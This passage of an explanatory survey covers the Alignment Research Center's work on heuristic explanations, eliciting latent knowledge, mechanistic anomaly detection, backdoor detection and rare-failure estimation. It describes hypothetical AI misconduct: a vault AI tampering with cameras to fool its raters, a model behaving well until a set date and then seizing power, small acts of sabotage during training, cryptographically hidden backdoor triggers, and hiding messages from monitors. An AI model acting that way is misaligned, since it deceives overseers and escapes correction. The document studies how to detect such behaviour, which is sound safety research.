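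Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, in general, the correlation between different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero, provided that neither input is a multiple of the other. The result uses an approximation from the theory of wide networks that drops the smaller effects of finite width. It also guarantees less independence than random reversible circuits of polynomial size provide, where the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small. A network might need exponential width to match that.

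Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and take no position on whether it is true. The coincidence is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As stated, this property does not look rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of all-negative outputs per network is 1. If the outputs are close enough to independent, about 37% of random networks have none. A verifier that had to accept all of those networks could not reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture could be repaired by looking at only half of the output numbers, which would lower the probability of the coincidence from 37% to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

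### Measuring an explanation in bits

The conjecture treats advice as either acceptable or not. Researchers who want to search for explanations also need to know how much each one explains. In 2024 Hilton proposed a measure called *surprise accounting*, in Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

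An event of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. A good explanation makes the sum of two surprises small. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which counts how many things in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second is the surprise that remains given the explanation, which is whatever it still leaves to chance.

Hilton illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight input bits. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine the same eight bits into a single bit, and a final OR gate joins the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

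| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also: how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also: each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs had an even chance of being FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND, and reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to 0.415.

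The pattern of the NOT gates shows that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125. That raises the final gate's chance of outputting TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The pattern takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. Its value becomes clear only when it is combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, which takes 7 more bits. Together, the two patterns show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final gate always outputs TRUE.

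We shouldn't expect to get below 23 bits. Hilton chose the top half at random and made the bottom half by copying and negating it, so the explanation contains everything he did to force the result. More generally, he suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of facts a network has memorized, if no shorter explanation exists.

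Hilton hoped to apply this to real networks by giving an explanation adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to minimize its total surprise while the network trains. One obstacle is that the number of bits depends on what else the circuit could have been, and nobody has found a general way to choose the alternatives. The OR gate adds one bit because the only alternative was an AND gate. If all sixteen possible two-input gates had been equally likely, it would have added four.

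### Why not simply prove it

In Hilton's circuit, the best explanation is also a proof. ARC does not expect this to hold for large networks, partly because of an experiment in formal verification. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of several numbers. They then wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on its accuracy.

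A brute-force proof checks every input, so it gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but worthless. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for the same length. This supports the idea that understanding a network makes it easier to verify, but the bounds still became looser as the proofs became shorter.

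In its post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) attributes this to what a proof has to rule out. Suppose that in an image network, one unit detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. A proof about the later unit must show that no other unit cancels the signal. Each such interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst about every term, even those that have nothing to do with how the network works. A heuristic explanation assumes that no unit cancels the signal until someone finds one that does. When ARC wrote such an explanation for the same small transformer, it approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

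Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate of the accuracy carries no guarantee, because it is only as good as the search for structure behind it. The no-coincidence principle offers some reassurance, since it implies that if an estimate is badly wrong, there is structure left to find.

### Whether logic and statistics belong together

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months at ARC in 2024 and left doubting that there could be a theory of heuristic arguments. As he recounts in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, he thought ARC was trying to merge two separate things, logical deduction and statistical models in which many quantities are independent. Simple statistical patterns appear in number theory, but they also appear nearly everywhere else. The colours of cats follow predictable statistics too, and this doesn't imply a combined theory of statistics and cats. He saw examples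 such as the twin primes as accidental overlaps between the two subjects.

He later changed his mind because of the no-coincidence principle, after a conversation with Scott Aaronson. A complete list of reasons why a circuit might always output 0 has to include statistical reasons, logical reasons and mixtures of the two. An example of a statistical reason is that the output depends on only three input bits, so there are just eight cases, and the chance that all of them give 0 is 1 in 256, which is small but not astonishing. An example of a logical reason is that the circuit searches a range of numbers for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 1 if it finds one, so it always outputs 0 if the hypothesis is true. Requiring a reason whenever a circuit always outputs 0 therefore creates a problem that neither subject covers alone.

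Vaintrob still expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements of the same kind as the Riemann hypothesis have no proof, so we will be unable to find the reasons for some surprising behaviour. Cryptography poses a more practical problem, because a circuit can behave surprisingly for a reason that nobody can check, or even guess, without a secret key. He therefore doubts that heuristic arguments will help much against an AI system that hides messages in its output using cryptography.

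Neither limit directly refutes the computational conjecture. Its verifier only has to distinguish a circuit with property P from typical random circuits, not prove that the circuit has P. A circuit that tests the Riemann hypothesis looks very different from a random one, whether or not the hypothesis is provable. In the cryptographic case, the conjecture requires only that good advice exists, and that advice could include the secret key. But a safety method also requires finding the advice, and the conjecture doesn't provide a way to do that. ARC proposes handling deliberately obfuscated networks by recording structure as it forms during training.

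Vaintrob also thought that ARC did not yet have exciting enough results to show that the field would be productive. He advised it to spend less time on universal questions about logic and cryptography and more on the statistics of particular systems. ARC has since done so, but it has made less progress on the work that depends on finding structure. Winer acknowledges in his overview for ARC that its researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

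## Latent knowledge and mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC's interest in explaining neural networks comes from a safety problem it described before it published on heuristic arguments. People may judge an AI system's results to be good when they are bad, even though the system's calculations contain information that would change their minds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting the system to report that information.

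### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery using a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

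Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One may stop a robber, while another lets the robber take the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of the diamond. Both get the same rating if the footage is the same. More cameras would make tampering harder, but ARC doesn't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool every camera, and its owners would have to keep adding sensors to guard against it.

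The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Engineers can train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones.

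This training may produce the wrong reporter. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of objects and places. A *direct translator* would find the points where the diamond is and describe their location in human terms, such as "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* would instead calculate what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. If the tampering is good enough to fool that person, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

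In the easy cases both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. Mistakes in the training data give the human simulator a lower loss. If people mislabel 10 videos out of 10,000, a human simulator that reproduces their mistakes matches all 10,000 labels, and a direct translator matches only 9,990. Christiano and colleagues have no argument that gradient descent wouldn't find the human simulator, though they don't claim that it would. If it did find the human simulator, the system would again get good ratings for tampering that fools people.

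### Asking whether the reason has changed

Over the following year, ARC moved to a different approach, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes. It does not need a model that answers questions:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the model so consistently predicts footage of a safe diamond in these situations.
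3. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe in a new situation, check whether π accounts for this prediction too.
4. If it does not, treat the prediction as suspect, even if nobody can tell what is wrong.

ARC uses the term *mechanistic anomaly detection* for flagging an input on which a model's output looks normal but arises for a different reason than in training. Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual measurements, such as factory parts that are far from the average size. It would not help in the diamond example, because good tampering produces ordinary footage.

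Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. The diamond usually looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but this time it's because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom copy. That explanation relies on the atoms staying in place under small disturbances, and the swap is a very large disturbance engineered to produce the same arrangement.

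The explanation has to refer to the model's weights and inputs. "The model predicts a stable diamond because engineers trained it to match reality" is true, but it applies equally to predictions of genuine and tampered footage.

### The premises of the argument

The case for mechanistic anomaly detection rests on five premises:

- In the training situations, the diamond almost always appears safe because it is safe.
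- The model's consistent predictions of a safe diamond have an explanation in terms of its weights and inputs.
- A program can find that explanation at a reasonable cost.
- A program can test whether the explanation covers one particular new prediction.
- Tampering makes the diamond appear safe through a different mechanism from the one in training, while harmless plans mostly use the same one.

The second premise needs heuristic arguments rather than proofs. The no-coincidence principle supports the premise, since millions of pixels that show the same diamond from several angles would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing explained them. But the Alignment Research Center does not expect anyone to prove, from the weights of a complex predictor, that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next, and the proven bounds were already loose for a small transformer.

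Anyone can prove that the model predicts a safe diamond on a given input by running the model and writing down every step. Such a proof is useless here because it works equally well whether or not the camera has been tampered with. A heuristic argument about the training situations, however, can fail on a new input, and ARC wants to use that failure to detect anomalies.

The third premise may be the weakest. ARC wrote that finding explanations seemed quite difficult and that there was a good chance it would be impossible, through this plan or any other.

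For the fourth premise, ARC proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to label mechanisms as good or bad. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The engineers choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of tampering and other bad reasons in training. A set S of reasons is *plausibly good* if

(sum of p_k for the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

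For each new prediction, a program searches for a plausibly good set that does not account for it, and raises an alarm if it finds one. Suppose a locked door accounts for 70% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, an alarm bell for 29.95% and tampering for 0.05%, and ε is 0.1%. Every plausibly good set must include the door and the bell but can leave out tampering, so the program accepts a prediction that depends on the door and flags one that depends on tampering.

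The rule also flags harmless mechanisms that are rare enough. If a billion equally common mechanisms can make the diamond appear safe and ε is one in a billion, a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them. ARC thinks such errors can be managed, for example by making ε smaller. The rule fails completely if someone can divide the explanation into individual cases, because a plausibly good set could then always leave out the new case.

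### A harmless plan that nobody has seen before

False alarms about new situations are a more serious threat to the fifth premise. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever defence against a real robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the method might flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

Mark Xu of ARC discussed this problem on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. Xu argued that if new inputs come from the same distribution as a million clean training examples, a program can flag every mechanism it has not seen before and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. That limit no longer holds when the world changes, as in Filan's example where the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess.

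Xu answers that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be in the vault for any reason. The program should check only the link between the diamond and its image, not how the AI protected the diamond. To find this link, ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose each sensor indicates a diamond in half of the training situations. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate a diamond in a quarter of the situations, but both do in half of them because a real diamond triggers both.

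Any good explanation of the training data must include this common cause, but it can leave out the very rare event in which tampering affects both sensors at once. Given a new prediction, the program looks for a partial explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading but not for their agreement. If someone has tampered with both sensors, it finds one in which a false picture explains the camera's reading and an unconnected substitute weight explains the plate's. If the AI has won the chess game, it finds no such explanation, because each reading depends on the diamond being there, and the explanation must include the fact that a diamond triggers both sensors in order to account for the training data.

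ARC thought this could plausibly work for simple explanations such as those in cumulant propagation, but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

### A model whose good behaviour is a strategy

Filan also describes a model that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model behaves perfectly throughout training. It follows the same plan on day 50, so it is not obvious that anything anomalous happens.

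Xu replied that an explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that its date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. A program could flag this change without knowing what the model was about to do.

Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, doubts this approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. He argues that a scheming model may betray its users for the same reason it does everything else, which is to gain power in the long term. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would therefore include the betrayal, while a narrow one would cause many false alarms. The model might also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, which would make the betrayal less unusual.

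Xu's reasoning still works against the broad definition. "The model does whatever gains it power" explains good behaviour only when combined with the fact that behaving well was the best way to gain power in training, and this stops being true when the model turns on its users. But an explanation this detailed will include many harmless facts that also stayed constant in training. Xu acknowledges that a model trained only on dates before 2024 might set off the same alarm when that year begins.

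How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. It concedes that this may not be enough if the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

### Matolcsi's other objections

Matolcsi expects harmless novelty to be common. Suppose a robber uses a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. He doubts that any definition could count this as the usual reason and still exclude tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off false alarms. His colleagues at ARC also expected false alarms, but only in stranger situations. Matolcsi notes that without an algorithm it is hard to say what they disagree about.

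He also examines a later proposal, which uses the fact that half-finished tampering produces contradictions. If someone deletes half of the actions from an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will agree that it has gone. If someone deletes half of the actions from a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi calls the idea clever but sees several difficulties:

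- The number of subsets to check grows exponentially. A plan with 20 actions already has about a million.
- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Carrying out only part of such a plan might not produce a contradiction.
- If a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended. The resulting contradiction would make an honest plan look malicious.

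ARC had no solution to the tampering robber problem, and Matolcsi saw no clear reason why heuristic arguments would be especially useful for the proposal.

ARC often works on an easier version of the problem, *safe distillation*, in which the definition of an anomaly is clear. A slow model T is trustworthy, and a fast model U has learned to give the same answers but may be scheming. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from T's, in about the time it takes to run U and without running T. Matolcsi is pessimistic about this too. For example, T might search every possible continuation of a chess game while U is a strong chess-playing network, and he cannot imagine matching parts of one to parts of the other. ARC regards safe distillation as a necessary step, so failure here would also count against the general method.

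ARC researchers have replied publicly to Matolcsi's posts. One counted false alarms among the most serious objections, but saw anomaly detection mainly as a test case for the more limited goal of a theory of heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks. In 2026, another agreed that an aligned AI might build a misaligned one, and explained that ARC does not promise to prevent this. The replies narrow ARC's claims for the method but do not provide the missing algorithm.

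### A game with a hidden trigger

Backdoors offer a way to study the problem without first defining a "reason". A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function corresponds to a cooperative model, and the altered function to a deceptive one. They define a game:

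1. An attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from an agreed class F. Every function in F outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

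The defender has a complete description of the function and can draw random examples of its behaviour. The class is defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

The trigger x* has to be picked at random after the attacker has chosen f, because an attacker who knew x* in advance could sometimes leave the defender guessing. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose the f that outputs 1 at x*, and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would then see a random function from the class and an unrelated random input.

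For a defender with unlimited computing power, the highest achievable probability of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) ),

where Θ stands for a quantity of that size, up to a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the dimension is 1, because no such function outputs 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. The defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

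The defender wins by relearning the function from about 1/(5ε) examples of its behaviour, few enough that they will probably miss every input the attacker changed. The defender uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats this many times with new examples, and takes a majority vote. If the function's own answer differs from the vote, the defender rejects the function.

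This strategy takes exponential time in general, but a similar one is fast for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues still find it unsatisfying as a response to deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

They also found a defence that doesn't involve learning, for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender only counts how many bits the tree checks on the suspicious input.

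For example, suppose every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If the original tree checks a bits on the trigger and the altered tree checks b, the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. But the original tree checks 20 or more bits on less than 0.1% of random inputs, so the altered tree must almost always check more than 20 bits on the trigger. A defender who rejects whenever the tree checks 20 or more bits will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

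This defence is *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reaches its answer on the suspicious input, without running it on any other. It is the closest thing in the paper to what ARC wants for neural networks, but extending it won't be simple. For example, looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor in a formula made of AND and OR gates. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so no combination is unusual.

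### Circuits that hide their triggers

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits in general, given two assumptions from cryptography. The first is that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, exist. The second is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such a program from well-studied assumptions.

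The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to turn each input into a random-looking bit, then scrambles the circuit to get f. After learning x*, the attacker makes a *punctured* key, which produces the same bits on all other inputs but gives no usable information about the bit at x*. The attacker then builds a new circuit that has the wrong bit for x* written into it and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. Scrambling this circuit gives f*.

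To see why the defender can't detect the change, suppose the attacker had written in the correct bit. The circuit would then behave exactly like f, so scrambling would make the two indistinguishable. The circuit with the wrong bit differs only at x*, and a defender who can't work out the correct bit can't tell that it is wrong. An efficient defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing. The obstacle is purely computational, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

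This rules out an efficient detector that works for every circuit when given only the finished circuit. It is weaker evidence about trained networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though it could produce networks obfuscated in a looser sense. Engineers can also watch the whole training process, as ARC proposes to do, and a defender in the game who had the original key could easily find the trigger.

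The positive results don't transfer directly either, because the defences rely on the trigger being chosen at random, and a deceptive model wouldn't have to use such a trigger.

### Tests on language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether simple detectors could flag a change in how a model reaches its answers. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, sentiment classification and questions about city populations.

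Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, which served as examples of normal behavior, and tested them on hard questions with names they had not seen. A typical detector measured how far the model's activations were from their average on the easy questions, relative to their usual spread.

The results use a score called AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen Bob-like example as more anomalous than a randomly chosen Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the detectors had only the trusted examples to learn from, the best one averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best average rose to 0.94 and 0.79 when they could also use the unlabelled test examples. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

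| Task | Mistral 7B, mean AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on both the population and sentiment tasks, so the detectors' poor scores there are real failures. Trying more methods helped little because most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

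One result supports the idea behind anomaly detection. The best Llama detector that used only trusted examples scored 0.76 when the correct answer and the faulty rule agreed, and 0.77 when they differed. It could therefore detect a difference inside the model even when the output was the same. But that difference may not have been in the reasoning. In most tasks, detection was easier when the data used only the names Alice and Bob, which suggests that detectors were partly recognizing the names.

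Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. Their experiment does not test ARC's proposal, because the detectors look for statistically unusual activations and never use an explanation of the model's behaviour.

### A proposal without a conjecture

Some researchers outside ARC are trying to make the problem more precise. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan for mechanistic anomaly detection, aims in part to formulate concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

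In his June 2026 overview for ARC, Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the organization's plan. He thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers intended. But he writes that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He cannot explain how the method would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put off the work while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

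## Estimating failures too rare to sample

ARC's other proposed application, *low probability estimation*, is estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in random samples. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, it does not require a definition of "the usual reason". Each problem consists of a model, a distribution of inputs and an exact test for the bad output, so the answer is a fixed mathematical quantity, although calculating it exactly would take too much computation.

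### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its inputs and engineers run n random tests. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of one in 100,000, the model passes every test about 90% of the time. With a failure rate of one in a trillion, it almost always does. Passing every test is therefore weak evidence for one rate over the other, although the first is ten million times higher. If no test fails, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 here.

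Failure rates this low matter once enough people use the model. A model that fails once in ten million inputs has a 99.9% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, but at a billion inputs a day it will fail about a hundred times daily. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues say they measure rare failures because people now query language models billions of times a day.

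Changes in the inputs can also make a rare failure common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, considers this the main reason to study tiny probabilities. His example is a model that checks whether it is 2032 yet and behaves normally until then. The failure rate is close to zero on today's documents because the check almost never succeeds, but in 2032 it will succeed on nearly every input. An estimate made today would not predict how much harm the model will do then, though engineers could work to lower the estimated probability before 2032.

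### Training against an estimate

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how such estimates could be used in training:

1. Build a *catastrophe detector* C, which examines the output of a model M and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C could be a group of AI systems that investigate each output at length. This may be too slow to run on every input once the model is in use.
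2. Search for a distribution D of inputs that makes the probability of catastrophe, E[C(M(x))] for x drawn from D, as high as possible.
3. At the same time, adjust M's weights to make that probability as low as possible.

Ordinary adversarial training works similarly, but it requires specific inputs on which the model fails. To catch the model in Hilton's example, engineers would have to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, and a capable model might notice a wrong detail. With a good estimator, they would only need a distribution that includes a convincing newspaper somewhere. Hilton suggests randomizing the details the engineers cannot know, such as the president's name.

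He imagines a network in which three units each detect one such detail, and the failure occurs only if all three are active. An estimator that reads the weights could find this arrangement and assign a probability to it, even if nobody knew what would activate each unit. Training could then lower the estimate by removing the arrangement.

ARC gives a numerical example of how much such structure could save. Suppose that C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

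10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding one catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each, or about 3 million in total.

Three million is a rough minimum, because a million samples miss a one-in-a-million condition 37% of the time. With a hundred million samples per condition, each estimate would typically be within 10% of the truth, and the total of 300 million would still be far below 10¹⁸. But the saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the first two always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate.

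### Rare words from small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimators on a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. A language model reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for how well it would fit next. In place of a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that one chosen token, such as "tree", would get the highest logit.

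The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. They covered eight input distributions, one of which consisted of hexadecimal characters. In each distribution, every token was drawn independently, so the inputs were much simpler than real text.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then tested the estimators on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator could use as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. A one-in-a-billion token would appear in only about one of every 15,000 sets of 65,536 random samples.

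Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the target more often, then gives each success less weight to compensate. Suppose the new distribution makes every triggering input a thousand times more likely, and 10,000 samples from it produce the target ten times. Each success counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is 10 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The two methods choose the new distribution differently:

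- *Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) changes the probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the target's logit, to favour tokens that seem likely to raise it.
- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) starts from a random input and repeatedly replaces tokens, favouring changes that raise the target's logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work together. To propose replacements, it borrows a technique that researchers developed for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

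The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*. They run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its activations or logits to unseen cases, without searching for inputs that produce the target.

The simpler of these, *Gaussian logit difference* (GLD), fits a normal distribution to the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit. If the gap averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2, the target comes first only when the gap falls five standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million under a normal distribution. But Wu and Hilton found that a normal distribution fitted to typical inputs described the extremes poorly, and low probabilities depend on the extremes.

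*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) was ARC's attempt to do better. It splits the activations in the model's final hidden layer into two parts, one along a single direction chosen for the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every input, so n inputs produce n² artificial examples, and 65,536 inputs would give about 4.3 billion. A sorting technique counts the successes without checking each combination.

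QLD can give a nonzero estimate for an event that no sample contains. Suppose each part is a single number and the model outputs the target when the sum of the two parts is above 10. Two inputs give the pairs (7, 1) and (2, 6), which both add up to 8, so sampling estimates a probability of 0. QLD also combines parts from different inputs, which gives 7 + 6 = 13 and 2 + 1 = 3. One of the four sums is above 10, so QLD estimates 1/4. This applies the presumption of independence, and the estimate is too high if large values of the first part only occur with small values of the second.

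### Which methods won

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate q to the true probability p, so a tenfold error in the same direction counts equally for a one-in-100,000 token and a one-in-a-billion token. Errors on the rarest tokens would barely affect mean squared error. The Itakura–Saito loss is also larger for underestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

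Both importance sampling methods had lower average losses than QLD, which did better than GLD and naive sampling. At these probabilities, naive sampling amounts to guessing the same constant for every token. Hilton says in his talk that black-box methods are "kind of in the lead", though he admits that "black-box" is a loose label because importance sampling uses gradients from inside the model.

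This result counts against the case for deduction, since QLD, the method closest to ARC's ideas, lost to methods that search for inputs. But it was a weak test, because QLD uses only the final hidden layer, and Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the earlier layers. QLD also learns what the activations look like from samples, whereas ARC wants to deduce estimates from the network's structure.

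ARC still expects importance sampling to fail in the worst cases, because it has to find inputs that cause the failure. Hilton's example uses a cryptographic hash function. Suppose a model fails only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with sixty zero bits. No known method finds such an input much faster than trying about 2⁶⁰ inputs, so importance sampling would estimate a probability of 0. An estimator that recognized SHA-256 in the model's weights could presume that the hash's output bits are independent and estimate 2⁻⁶⁰.

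### A different score, a different winner

Later work makes the ranking less certain. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that the two importance-sampling methods often find no successful inputs for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of exactly 0, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula, ax^c + b, before scoring them. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

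Parulekar and Liu instead score the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at 0:

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite, and α determines how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal at α = 1.5. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Each token's loss is also multiplied by a power of q so that rare and less rare tokens count about equally.

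Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results, and added a new method based on *multilevel splitting*. The new method starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, and randomly changes copies of them until it has 2,000 new sets that are at least as close. It then repeats this. Each round multiplies the probability by about 0.4, so reaching a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

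The losses below (lower is better) are for the one-layer model with α = 1.5 on four of the eight input distributions, listed by their short names.

| Input distribution | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 539 | 118 | 53 | 35 |
| camel | 149 | 660 | 126 | 15 |
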